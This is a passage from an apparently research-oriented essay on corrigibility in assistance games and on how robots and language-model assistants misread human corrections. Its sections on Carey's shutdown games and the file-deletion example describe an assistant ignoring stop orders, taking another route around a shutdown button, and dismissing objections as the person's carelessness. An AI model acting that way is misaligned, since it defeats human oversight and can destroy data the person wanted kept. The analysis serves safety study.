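Robots have misread real people in this way. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy et al., 2018) describes a robot arm carrying a cup near a person. She pushes the arm away because she wants it farther from her. None of the robot's possible goals involves distance from people, but some involve distance from the table, which her push also changes. The robot concludes that she wants the cup carried closer to the table.

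Their remedy is to estimate whether the correction makes sense under any goal the robot knows. The robot works out how her push changed the features it can represent, and then the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount. If she pushed straight down towards the table, the two pushes are nearly equal and she probably meant the table. If she pushed mostly sideways, she used far more force than that goal required, so she probably meant something else. The robot's confidence that it understands her is

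confidence = k / (2(‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where u is her push, u* is the smallest equivalent push and k is the number of dimensions in which she could push. The lower the confidence, the less the robot changes its estimate of her goal, and if it is sure that it hasn't understood, it learns nothing.

Bobu and colleagues had 12 people correct the arm in four household tasks, two of which involved a feature the robot didn't know about. In those two, the cautious robot got significantly closer to the behaviour people were trying to teach than a robot that learned from every push. In the other two, there was no significant difference. Participants also noticed fewer unwanted changes. But they didn't rate the cautious robot significantly higher at completing the task or understanding what they wanted, which makes sense, because the method only keeps the robot from learning something false. The study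 was small, and ten of the 12 participants had technical backgrounds.

The same group extended the method to full demonstrations in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020). Twelve people guided the arm along a path that kept a cup of coffee away from their bodies. The robot could represent only efficiency, distance from the table and distance from a laptop. As hoped, it spread its belief roughly evenly over its goals and had low confidence in all of them.

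Then the researchers changed the starting position so that some paths that avoided the person also avoided the laptop. The robot inferred from one such path, with high confidence, that the person cared about the laptop. So when a listed goal happens to fit the evidence, the robot can fail to detect that the true goal is missing.

Bobu and colleagues expect this problem to grow as the hypothesis space becomes more expressive. With more goals available, at least one will fit nearly any single input, so the robot will mistake a missing goal for slight noise. It would need many more inputs before no single goal could fit them all. This is a concern for lists written by language models, which can produce a plausible reason for almost any remark. After the person says "stop", a proposer might add "wants the files deleted after the backup finishes". That goal explains the objection, so the assistant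 can go back to planning the deletion.

Learning less from a correction is also different from obeying it. In the file example, poor fit led the assistant to conclude that the person was careless. A robot using the method of Bobu and colleagues would instead suspect a problem with its own list of goals, but it would still have to decide what to do next. They suggest that a robot working jointly with someone could stop and ask for clarification, while for a robot doing a task near someone who occasionally corrects it, it may be appropriate to dismiss corrections it can't explain and carry on. Carrying on may be harmless if the correction is a push on the arm, but if it is an order to stop, the robot would be doing what the off switch was meant to prevent.

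### Mistakes about what the person could have done

An assistant can also misread a person even when her true goal is on its list, if it is wrong about which options she considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging and wants to pay more for fewer peanuts.

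One set of simulations tested several kinds of mistaken assumption about a person's options, in small grid worlds where the robot's prior always included the true reward. The median loss was zero for every kind, so these mistakes often did no harm. The large losses came when the robot assumed the person had options she didn't have, including the best one, and also overlooked some that she did have. In the extreme case, her choice looks like the worst possible one for her true goal, and the robot comes to believe the opposite of what it should.

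Robots will inevitably misjudge people's options, and *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) examines whether they should err toward overestimating or underestimating them. In its example, a user with limited control of a robot arm tries to keep a cup of coffee upright but spills most of it. A robot that assumes she could have spilled none will conclude that she wanted to spill it. The paper proves that overestimating people's options leads, at worst, to complete confidence in the wrong reward, while underestimating them leads, at worst, to learning nothing. The proofs assume that people always make the best choice available to them.

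An off switch gives the person very few options. If she approves of the clean-up but wants to keep the raw data, and can only choose "allow" or "stop", she has to press "stop". An assistant that believes she could have typed "keep the raw data" may take her silence as evidence that she doesn't mind losing it.

### Orders that no listed goal supports

Many robots in this literature act on a single best estimate of the person's preferences. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot follows an order only if some preferences it can represent make the ordered action the best choice. In their example, the robot has three actions, scored on two features as (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the reward is a weighted sum of the features. No weights make the middle action the single best, so the robot will never carry it out when ordered to.

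The same applies to a stop in the file example once the reproducibility goal is gone. Stopping is worth zero under both remaining goals, while deleting is worth 10 under one and 5 under the other, so no reweighting of the two can make stopping the better choice.

Milli and colleagues found that including irrelevant features in the robot's model is safer than leaving out relevant ones. The extra features made the robot more obedient, and it still served the person better than blind obedience would have. They recommend giving robots a more complex model so that the robots err towards obeying. This is an argument for having the language model propose a long list of goals. However, the result comes from a simple model in which reward is a weighted sum of features, and goals written in sentences may behave differently.

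They also propose a way for a robot to detect that its model is inadequate. The robot can ignore its prior and estimate the person's preferences as those that make the person's orders most probable. If its model is adequate, it should then nearly always obey the first order. If it would disobey, its model is probably missing something, and it can switch to obeying. Like the method of Bobu and colleagues, this tests the whole list of hypotheses against the evidence, which ordinary updating doesn't do.

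### When the assistant decides whether to obey

Carey's games show what harm such an error can do when the assistant also decides whether to obey a shutdown order. The unknown θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. A risky plan is worth 2 to the person if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, while a safe alternative is worth 1. In one case out of ten, a sign error in the assistant's reward function makes it calculate +54 instead of −50. The risky plan then looks good to the assistant whatever θ is, as if a list of hypotheses had left out the goal under which the plan is harmful.

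The faulty assistant carries out the risky plan whatever the person says. She loses 50 in 5% of games as a result, which lowers her average by 2.5. Since she can never gain more than 2 in a game, no strategy gives her a positive average. A shutdown button changes nothing if the assistant decides whether to obey it. If the designers hard-wire obedience to the button, she can order the safe alternative and press the button when the assistant ignores her, which gives her an average of 0.9.

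But hard-wiring works only if the assistant can't avoid the button. If another route leads to the same outcome, the faulty assistant takes it, because the person might press the button if the assistant went past it. Carey also tried rewarding the assistant for accepting shutdown. A large reward led even the sound assistant to shut itself down, which left the person with nothing. A reward equal to what the assistant otherwise expected to receive worked only when avoiding the button had a small disadvantage, and it failed when avoiding the button had a small advantage.

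Carey chose these numbers to show that the failure is possible, so they don't show how common it is. But the argument for a safeguard outside the assistant's beliefs doesn't depend on them. An assistant that relies on uncertainty alone would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter. Carey considers this intractable in practice, and so prefers a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small, verified component working correctly. A shutdown button is meant for cases where everything else has failed, including cases where the list of goals is incomplete.

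### A true goal with too little weight

A goal with too little probability can recover, unlike a missing one. Here is how the reliable-or-careless illustration comes out for three starting probabilities of the reproducibility goal:

| Starting probability | Deleting is harmful: after one stop | After two | Person is careless: after one stop | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 92% | 26% | 13% |
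| 1% | 20% | 51% | 63% | 51% |
| Goal missing | 0% | 0% | 77% | 99% |

When the true goal has a weight of only 1%, the assistant mostly treats the first objection as the person's mistake. It still estimates that deleting is worth about 3, and a second objection lowers the estimate to about −6. But Δ starts at −0.15, so the assistant wouldn't have asked in the first place. It recovers only if something makes it wait long enough to hear two objections.

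A stop is also unusually informative because, in this example, it is very likely under one goal and very unlikely under the others. Much of what people do fits several goals, and *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* shows how this can leave a person unable to redirect a robot even though she is perfectly rational and the robot's list of possible goals includes hers.

The paper's example is a building task with two possible shapes. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person adds one more, then the robot adds another. The wide shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

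The robot is literal-minded, meaning that it assumes the person acts as she would if she were working alone. If she wanted the wide shape, she would certainly put her block at the side. If she wanted the tall one, she would be indifferent between side and top, so she would choose the side half the time. Let b be the robot's prior probability for the wide shape. After she places a block at the side, its posterior is

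b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

This is the highest probability the robot can give her true goal after seeing her move, however rational it takes her to be. If b is below one third, this maximum is below one half, and the robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely. When b is 0.2, for example, the probability rises to at most one third, so the robot puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the tall shape and adds a block at the side, so she gets the wrong shape either way.

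In general, if the true goal allows k equally good moves and its rival allows m, a move that suits both multiplies the odds of the true goal by m/k, which is 2 here. A few such moves might be enough to correct the robot in a longer task, but here it acts after only one.

Some language-model scorers could do worse than the literal-minded robot. If a scorer rates only how well a remark fits each goal, without considering what else the person might have said, a remark that fits both goals gets the same rating for each, and the odds between them don't change.

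### Reading actions as signals

The paper's remedy is for the robot to assume that the person chooses her move partly to inform it. It calls this combination pragmatic–pedagogic, because the person teaches and the robot interprets her actions as teaching. The robot reasons in four stages:

1. It works out what a person working alone would do for each goal.
2. It works out how a literal-minded robot would respond to each move.
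3. It works out which move a person would choose if she anticipated that response.
4. It interprets her actual move as the choice of that more strategic person.

In the building task, a person who wants the tall shape is no longer indifferent between putting her block on top and putting it at the side. She chooses the top because a slightly unpredictable literal-minded robot is then almost sure to finish correctly, whereas after a block at the side it might add another there and spoil the shape. A block at the side therefore now indicates the wide shape, and that one move makes the robot certain of it from any nonzero prior.

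The guarantee requires that the best signals for different goals never overlap, that signalling doesn't make the final result worse, and that the person is perfectly rational in the limit. If her best move signals two goals at once, the robot learns only part of what it needs, and the paper leaves that case to future work. The rationality required can be extreme. When the prior for the wide shape is below one third, the person's advantage from signalling shrinks exponentially as the imagined literal-minded robot becomes more predictable, so she must be correspondingly more precise.

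A pragmatic robot can do worse than a literal one when people aren't signalling. Suppose people want the wide shape one time in five. The literal robot always builds the tall one, so it is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot is right every time if people signal as expected. If they act as they would alone, it misreads half of those who want the tall shape and is right only 60% of the time. The paper acknowledges a concern from earlier work that pragmatic robots may be more sensitive to wrong assumptions about people, but argues that they at least respond more to what people do, which gives people more control over the outcome. That seems to be an advantage for someone who knows how the robot will interpret her moves. The paper computes its results for the building task without human participants, so we don't yet know whether people would learn the convention.

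Conversation would also make the calculation harder. The algorithm checks every combination of goal, human action and robot action. This is easy with two shapes and two places to put a block, but in a chat the person's possible actions are all the sentences she could type.

Pragmatic reading can't add a goal that is missing from the list. If the person wants a third shape that also starts with a block at the side, the literal-minded robot stays unsure which of its two shapes she wants, while the pragmatic robot becomes certain that she wants the wide one.

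## What happens when the probabilities contradict each other

The assistant in the previous section had the wrong goals on its list, but its probabilities for them were consistent with each other. Theorem 1 shows that Δ is never negative when the assistant acts on a single consistent belief, even a wrong one. A language model may not have such a belief. It answers each prompt separately, and its estimate of the chance that deleting the files would do harm can change with the prompt's wording. If the assistant uses one prompt to score acting and another to score deferring, the two scores may rest on different beliefs, and Δ can be negative.

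### What a consistent belief requires

By the law of total probability, the chance of harm is the average of the chances of harm under each goal, weighted by how probable each goal is:

Pr(harm) = Σ Pr(goal) × Pr(harm given goal)

In the file example, deletion is harmful only if the person wants reproducible results, so the chance of harm is 0.70 × 0 + 0.20 × 0 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.10.

The martingale property applies the same idea to beliefs over time. Today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities that the assistant expects to have after hearing the person's answer:

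Pr_now(harm) = E[Pr_later(harm)]

Suppose the chance of harm starts at 10% for the person from the previous section, who is probably reliable but might be careless. The assistant expects to hear "stop" about 13% of the time, which would raise that chance to 73%. The rest of the time it expects a yes, which would lower the chance to about 0.4%. Weighted by how likely each answer is, these average out at 10%. The assistant knows its belief will move, but it can't expect a net shift in either direction. As *The Principle of Redundant Reflection* (2025) points out, this follows immediately from the law of total probability, with the possible answers taking the place of the goals.

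If the person's "stop" takes effect automatically, the assistant needs only the first rule, which is to score deferring and acting with the same goal probabilities. If the assistant receives the person's answer and then decides for itself what to do, it also needs the second rule.

In *The Value of Knowledge*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms shows where Good's theorem about free information uses the martingale property. The theorem relies on the agent being able to ignore the answer and still expect the same average score as it would get by choosing now. The agent can expect this if its beliefs have the martingale property, meaning that the average of its possible later beliefs, weighted by its current probabilities, equals its current belief. If the two differ, the same action can have a different average score after the answer.

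Skyrms also shows that the theorem holds even when nobody can say exactly what the agent learned or by what rule it changed its mind, as long as the agent regards the change as a legitimate way of learning. That is encouraging for assistants whose scorer is a black box. But a change isn't legitimate just because the average later belief matches the current one. Skyrms imagines a prisoner who expects a "mindworm" to make her update on the opposite of whatever she observes. Similarly, suppose deleting the files is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and the scorer reads every no as a yes and every yes as a no. The average later belief still matches the current 50%. An assistant that checked only the averages would value the question at +5, since half the time it would end up sure that deletion was worth +10. In fact, it would delete the files exactly when that was harmful, so the question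 would be worth −5.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle rules out this kind of contradiction. Under this principle, if the assistant learned that its later probability would be 73%, it should adopt 73% now.

### Two answers to the same question

Suppose the designers have the assistant score acting and deferring separately. It scores acting by prompting the language model directly for the probability that the deletion does harm, which gives 2%. It scores deferring by simulating a person with each goal and weighting the results, and those weights imply a 10% chance of harm. In both calculations, a good deletion is worth 8.89 on average and a harmful one is worth −20.

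| Chance of harm used | Acting at once | Deferring | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% for both | 8.31 | 8.71 | 0.40 |
| 10% for both | 6.00 | 8.00 | 2.00 |
| 2% for acting, 10% for deferring | 8.31 | 8.00 | −0.31 |
| 10% for acting, 2% for deferring | 6.00 | 8.71 | 2.71 |

In the third row, the assistant turns down a free check by a person who never makes mistakes, even though it would favour the check if it used either of its beliefs consistently. Going through the goals made the assistant more aware of how the deletion could go wrong, but this lowered only the score for deferring, so asking looked worse.

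A smaller contradiction can also make Δ negative. With the direct answer at 2%, this happens once the simulated chance of harm passes 6.5%. The smaller Δ is initially, the smaller the contradiction that can change its sign, so an assistant that is already nearly sure of its plan is the most vulnerable to this reversal.

The error is easier to see when the person's reply contains no information. Suppose she answers "hm", and the scorer, run again on the longer conversation, raises the chance of harm from 2% to 10%. The value of the best action falls from 8.31 to 6.00, so the assistant would calculate that asking lost it 2.31. If the same reply lowered the chance from 10% to 2%, asking would seem to gain 2.31. The same spurious 2.31 appears in the last two rows of the table, where −0.31 is the consistent value, 2.00, minus 2.31, and 2.71 is the consistent value, 0.40, plus 2.31.

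Contradictory probabilities can also make an assistant ask too many questions. *Martingale Score* (2025) measures how well a language model's starting belief predicts the direction of its updates, and treats predictable updates as a sign that the belief is entrenched. An assistant that leans towards deleting, and becomes more confident in that choice whatever the simulated person replies, will assign value to questions that teach it nothing. An observer might mistake its frequent questions for caution.

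The contradiction in the table disappears if the assistant stores one set of goal weights and uses ordinary code to compute both scores from it. An assistant that listens before deciding must also update those weights by Bayes' rule instead of asking the model for new ones. Bayes' rule ensures the martingale property, which means that the expected weights after an answer equal the current weights. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use this property to prove that asking a question is never worth less than acting at once, but in one of their two tasks the assistant rescores its goals from scratch each turn, which does not enforce the property.

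### Duplicate goals, long goals and repeated evidence

A proposer can list the same goal more than once. Suppose it lists "free disk space", "clear some storage" and "make room on the server", and the scorer separately gives each one 0.70. After rescaling, the three copies together hold 87.5% of the probability, and reproducibility falls from 10% to about 4%. Δ drops from 2 to 0.83 only because the list describes one goal in three ways. Three copies of the reproducibility goal would instead raise Δ to 5. Copies of likely goals are probably more common, because a proposer will generate those goals more often. If the assistant keeps only three entries and all three are about disk space, the other goals are left out and Δ is zero.

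Within a single list, duplicates alone can't make Δ negative, because these weights still sum to one. But Δ can be negative if the number of copies changes between calls. For example, if the assistant scores acting with three copies and deferring with one, acting is worth 8.33 and deferring is worth 8.00, so Δ is −0.33.

Wording and length cause similar problems when the scorer uses the language model's own probability for a piece of text. That probability usually shrinks with every extra word, so using it as the prior makes goals that take longer to state seem less likely. If the reproducibility goal takes four more words than the others and each extra word halves its weight, its probability falls from 10% to 0.7%, and Δ falls to 0.14. This bias probably makes the system less cautious, because a goal with an exception, such as "free disk space but keep anything we might need for the paper",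 is longer than the same goal without one.

Scorers can also leave out the prior or count evidence twice. If the person's remark fits all three goals equally well, a scorer that rates only fit will give each goal a probability of one third. Δ is then 5, and the assistant would rather switch itself off than delete anything without permission. Counting evidence twice lowers Δ instead. If the goals start out equally likely and one remark favours them in the ratio 7:2:1, their probabilities are the original 70%, 20% and 10%. If that remark affects the weights twice, for instance because the scorer rereads the whole conversation and the assistant multiplies the new ratings into the old ones, the ratio becomes 49:4:1. The probability of the reproducibility goal falls below 2%, and Δ falls to 0.37. Counting the remark a third time takes Δ below 0.06. The assistant therefore becomes more certain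 with every turn, even if the person has added nothing.

### Noise and persistent contradiction

Some of these errors are random, so if the assistant asked for the chance of harm ten times, it might get ten slightly different answers. Suppose the answers from both routes centre on 10% and typically stray by three percentage points. The calculated Δ then centres on the correct 2.00, with a typical error of about 0.9, and is negative a little over 1% of the time. Averaging nine answers for each route cuts the typical error to 0.3 and makes a negative Δ very unlikely.

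Averaging doesn't help if one route centres on 2% and the other on 10%. It would only make the assistant more certain that Δ was −0.31.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) distinguishes noise from persistent contradiction by comparing a model's direct answer with the answer implied by its own case-by-case probabilities, using three different wordings. Variation in the gap between the two answers across wordings is noise. The persistent contradiction is the average gap, corrected for the noise that remains after averaging only three wordings. Potash finds both in current models.

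One possible source of persistent contradiction comes from research on human judgment. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, suggest that language models, like people, behave as if they drew a few sample cases from memory and then pulled the result towards 50%. In this account, an event with underlying probability θ gets an average judgment of

(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β)

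where N is the number of samples and β is the strength of the pull. With N at 10 and β at 0.5, a 10% chance of harm becomes 14%. Now split that 10% among five harmful goals with 2% each. Each one becomes 6.4%, so together they come to 32%, or 26% once the assistant has rescaled the whole list. The underlying probabilities agree perfectly, but the goal-by-goal route reports nearly twice as much harm as the direct question, and repeating the questions won't close the gap.

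Random noise can also turn into a lasting bias when the assistant picks the highest of several scores. If it drafts five equally useless questions and scores each with some random error, the highest-scoring one will look better than it is by a little more than one typical error. The assistant has to average repeated scores for each question before it chooses, because averaging the winning scores afterwards leaves the bias in place.

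### Why contradictions are a fault

The classical argument for coherence uses bets, such as a ticket that pays $1 if deleting the files would be harmful. The assistant's direct estimate makes 2 cents a fair price for the ticket, while its goal-by-goal estimate makes 10 cents fair. Someone could buy the ticket from the assistant at 2 cents and sell it back at 10, leaving the assistant 8 cents poorer whether or not deletion was harmful. Philosophers call a set of bets that guarantees a loss a Dutch book. *Quantum Dynamics Happens Only on Paper* (2023) gives the standard result that a set of probabilities avoids sure loss exactly when it obeys the usual rules of probability.

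The argument extends to beliefs over time. In an example from *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011), an investor buys 500 shares at $20 each, changes his mind overnight and sells them at $18. He loses $1,000, but changing his mind was not irrational. But if he was certain when he bought the shares that he would think $18 a fair price the next day, he accepted a sure loss. A person's current beliefs should therefore already account for any change they can foresee.

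A related principle applies when the list of goals can grow. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) describes a proposal by Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson that an agent's current probability should equal the probability it expects to have after becoming aware of new possibilities. If an assistant has found that a second call to its proposer usually reveals another way for a deletion to go wrong, it should raise its estimate of harm before making that call.

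Forgetting is an exception. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* discusses a weaker principle, that an agent's probability today should lie between the lowest and highest it might hold later, and finds that this principle holds for agents with perfect recall who always know what time it is. An assistant that drops old messages to save space can foresee that its beliefs will change without having any reason to change them now.

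Nobody trades tickets with a filing assistant, but refusing the free check has the same structure as the sure loss from those trades. By the assistant's own figures, refusing loses 0.40 if the chance of harm is 2% and 2.00 if it is 10%.

Accuracy is another reason to make the probabilities coherent. Zhu and Griffiths cite a proof that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set is closer to the truth. Here the assistant has in effect assigned 10% to harm and 98% to no harm. Changing these to 6% and 94% reduces the total squared error whether or not the deletion turns out to be harmful. With harm at 6%, Δ is 1.20.

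Making the probabilities coherent determines the sign of Δ but not its size. If asking carries a penalty of 1, an assistant that resolves the contradiction by settling on a probability of 6% or 10% will ask, but one that settles on 2% will delete the files.

### Reasoners with limited time

Full coherence is an unreasonable standard for any real reasoner. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, illustrate this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so the laws of probability require a reasoner to be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. Anyone who has worked out the digit can make a Dutch book against someone who hasn't. The philosophers Ian Hacking and Ellery Eells therefore called for a weaker standard that reasoners with limited time could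 meet.

Garrabrant and colleagues propose a standard called logical induction. It treats a reasoner's probabilities as daily prices for shares in mathematical statements, where a share is worth $1 if its statement is true, while a theorem prover slowly settles more of the statements. The reasoner meets the standard if no trader using an efficient strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. A trader who knows a few facts that the reasoner doesn't may still win a little, but cannot exploit a pattern for ever. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard.

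Much of what is required for deference then follows in approximate form. The reasoner's probabilities converge to coherent limits. Its current probability for a statement gets ever closer to the one it expects to assign later, so the martingale property holds approximately. The reasoner also comes to trust its later self. If it learns that it will assign a statement a probability above 80%, it assigns roughly 80% or more now. This trust has to be approximate, because exact knowledge of its own future probabilities would create paradoxes, such as a statement that is true only if the reasoner will doubt it.

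Trust can also be weaker than the reflection principle in another way. *Deference Done Better* (Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues, 2021) shows that strict reflection is impossible towards an expert who might be unsure of their own expertise. It replaces strict reflection with the condition that you would rather make any decision using the expert's opinions than your own. For an assistant deciding whether to ask, the expert is its later self, which it needs to trust only about the decision at hand. Asking can therefore be worthwhile even if the scorer is somewhat unsure of itself.

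Logical induction matters for deference mainly because it shows that the free-information argument doesn't depend on perfect coherence. But it gives little assurance about any particular decision. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and that their algorithm uses resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions. The standard also allows a limited total loss. That is reasonable for a trader who trades forever, but the early mistakes it permits could include deleting the only copy of the raw data.

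Ordinary language models don't have even the long-run guarantee. Filbry (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, reports that they generally violate Bayes' rule when they update during a conversation, though they do far better when they can reason at length and run code. How often these violations reverse a decision about whether to ask depends on their size relative to Δ.

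## Tests of language models' probability judgments

Contradictory probabilities can make an assistant turn down a check that has no downside, but only if the contradiction is large enough. Since 2024, researchers have measured how much language models' probabilities contradict each other, mostly with questions about the weather, the news or faulty machines. One group tested whether models could infer what a person wanted, and that test is the closest of these to an assistance game.

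### Early tests of coherence

Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two sizes of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England in 2025. The models estimated the probability of each event, of both together and of at least one of them, each in a separate prompt. Zhu and Griffiths then combined the answers into sums that must equal zero under the rules of probability. Some of the sums are balanced, with as many terms added as subtracted:

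P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

Others are unbalanced:

P(A) + P(B but not A) − P(A or B) = 0

Sums with equal numbers of added and subtracted terms came out close to zero on average. Sums with one extra added term came out too high, and sums with two came out even higher, as they do when people make the judgments.

The pull towards 50% in their sampling account could explain the pattern, because it adds the same constant, β / (N + 2β), to every judgment. These constants cancel in a balanced sum, but one is left over in the unbalanced sum above. It would be about 0.045 with 10 samples (N) and a pull (β) of 0.5. However, a rival account, in which random errors corrupt the samples, predicts the same pattern, and the models' answers couldn't be used to tell the two apart. Larger models' sums were closer to zero, though none reached it.

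Zhu and Griffiths didn't compare the answers with what happened, so their test can't show whether incoherent models are also inaccurate. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) could check this in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* because their questions, drawn from prediction markets and news reports, had already resolved. They tested eight models, including GPT-4o and o1-preview, with ten checks, one of which was the law of total probability. They scored each failure by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against the inconsistent answers. A forecaster that gives an event 50% and its opposite 60% scores about 0.01. The filing assistant that in effect gave harm 10% and no harm 98% would score about 0.03.

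More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. The correlation between consistency and accuracy was above 0.9 for some checks, including one on conditional probabilities, but weak for others. When Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's answers to satisfy particular checks, the answers became more consistent on those checks but not on the others. The model's forecasts were no more accurate, so consistency may be a sign of good judgment without causing it.

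### Judging through a hidden cause

Potash's test from October 2026 is closer to what an assistant does when it averages over goals. In one item, several sources have reported on whether a textile plant will close. Each source is either careful or careless, and the model has to judge which from how often its past reports were right. In separate calls, none of which includes the answers to the others, the model estimates:

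- P(X), the probability that the plant will close;
- P(z), the probability that a particular source is careful, and the probability that it is careless;
- P(X given z), the probability of closure in each of those cases.

The correct answers to this item fit together as the law of total probability requires:

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

The filing assistant faces the same kind of problem. The person's goal corresponds to the source's carefulness, and harm from the deletion corresponds to the closure. In other items, the model diagnoses a pump from an inspection log or judges a claim with several parts. Some items state every probability, while others use only words such as "usually".

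Potash measures the contradiction as a residual, which is the log-odds of the direct answer minus the log-odds of the answer implied by the separate cases. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). A residual of 0.1 corresponds to a difference of about 2.5 percentage points near 50% and about 0.9 points near 10%.

Seven models answered the same 90 items of this kind. Potash also put some items in three different wordings, to separate the noise from the contradiction that persists:

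| Model | Mean size of residual | Same gap in percentage points | Persistent part (95% interval) | Rewording noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 1.5 | 0.08 (0.02–0.13) | 0.16 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 1.9 | 0.00 (0.00–0.14) | 0.34 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 2.1 | 0.27 (0.10–0.40) | 0.30 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.21 (0.00–0.32) | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 3.5 | 0.28 (0.10–0.40) | 0.50 |
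| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 4.9 | 0.11 (0.00–0.25) | 0.53 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 6.1 | 0.35 (0.15–0.48) | 0.64 |

The persistent part can exceed the mean residual because the persistent part is a root-mean-square, which gives more weight to large contradictions. DeepSeek is almost exactly consistent on most items and badly inconsistent on a few. GLM and Gemini have the same mean residual, but GLM's comes mostly from noise, so averaging several answers would reduce it, while much of Gemini's would remain.

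The mean residuals varied widely by kind of item. On synthetic items that gave every number, no model's mean was above 0.055. On claims with several parts and only verbal descriptions of the evidence, the mean was 0.16 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 0.23 for Opus, 0.64 for Gemini and 0.80 for Haiku. These harder items are probably a better guide to how assistants would perform, since people don't attach probabilities to their remarks.

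The direction of the contradiction also matters, because the filing assistant undervalued asking only because its direct estimate of harm was the lower of the two. Gemini's direct answers tended to be lower than its case-by-case answers, while Haiku's and DeepSeek's tended to be higher. Potash takes this difference as a sign that the errors come from each model's training rather than a shared rule of thumb, which makes Zhu and Griffiths' single explanation less likely for current models. These tendencies were small compared with the variation between items, so subtracting a fixed correction would not remove the problem.

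Within every model, larger residuals went with larger errors, with rank correlations from 0.40 to 0.62. When the two answers differed by more than 0.5, the direct answer's error was about two to five times as large as when they differed by less than 0.1. This is partly because two answers that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The residual doesn't indicate which one is wrong. When Gemini's two answers differed widely, the case-by-case answer, which goes through the goals one by one, was closer to the truth 64% of the time, compared with 28% for Haiku. Across all items, the case-by-case answer was closer less than half the time for every model.

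Longer reasoning didn't make the models more consistent either. GPT-6.1 Sol and Opus were the most consistent and used about 400 and 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek used about 16,900. These models differ in many other ways, so Potash also compared different wordings of the same question put to the same model. The answers to the wording that drew out more reasoning were neither more nor less consistent. This is compatible with Filbry's finding that models update far better when they can reason at length and run code, because all seven of Potash's models did some reasoning, and Potash only compared more reasoning with less.

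An assistant also has to distinguish what would happen if it deleted files from what happened when other people deleted them. Past deletions may look safe because people mostly delete files they know are useless. Potash tested this distinction with tables of battery data in which technicians had chosen how to charge each battery. The models nearly always made the distinction correctly, although DeepSeek and GLM each gave one answer that repeated the rate in the table.

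This is a small preprint by a single author. The estimates of persistent contradiction rest on 57 items, so their intervals are wide. The models ran at different reasoning settings. Potash chose items whose true probabilities lay between 10% and 90%, so the results don't show how consistent the models would be about a harm with a 2% chance. Rare harms like this matter most for deference.

### Beliefs that drift

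An assistant that decides for itself after hearing an answer also needs its beliefs to have the martingale property, meaning that it can't expect them to shift in a particular direction. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested this in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* by having models generate continuations of a dataset. Their motivating example is a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. A language model could predict the next patient's result directly, or it could invent results for other patients first. The invented results contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change the prediction. If they do, the model is treating its own inventions as evidence, which Falck and colleagues call an introspective hallucination.

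In one experiment, GPT-4, Llama 2 and several other models read 50 simulated coin flips and then generated more. Most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian reasoner over 25 extra flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. The models strayed from that range more often over 100 flips. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from Bayesian behavior within 50 draws. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also departed from it when the data were sentences about symptoms and disease.

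An assistant does something similar when it estimates the value of a question by simulating the person's replies and reading them back. It usually simulates only one or two replies, so the better results over short runs are encouraging. However, those results come from tests on coin flips, using models that are several generations old.

More recent work applies the same idea to longer reasoning and to agents. *Martingale Score* tests models that reason step by step or debate a copy of themselves. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) examines the sequence of answers a model gives to one question, and treats the belief the answers settle on as the model's final belief. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) tests agents that update their beliefs as experimental results come in.

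The biochemistry study uses a second test, which compares how far a belief moves with how much uncertainty it loses. For a Bayesian reasoner, the two are equal on average. In the file example, the person's answer moves the chance of harm from 10% to either 73% or 0.4%. Movement, measured as the squared change, averages 0.060, and uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), also falls by 0.060 on average. If beliefs move more on average than uncertainty falls, the reasoner is overreacting to new information.

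### Inferring what a traveller wants

In *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025) had models act as flight-booking assistants. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights, which differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. The simulated user then told it which flight she preferred. For each feature, a user could strongly or weakly prefer high or low values, or have no preference, and there were 624 possible users. After each round, the researchers tested the model on 100 new sets of flights without giving it the answers.

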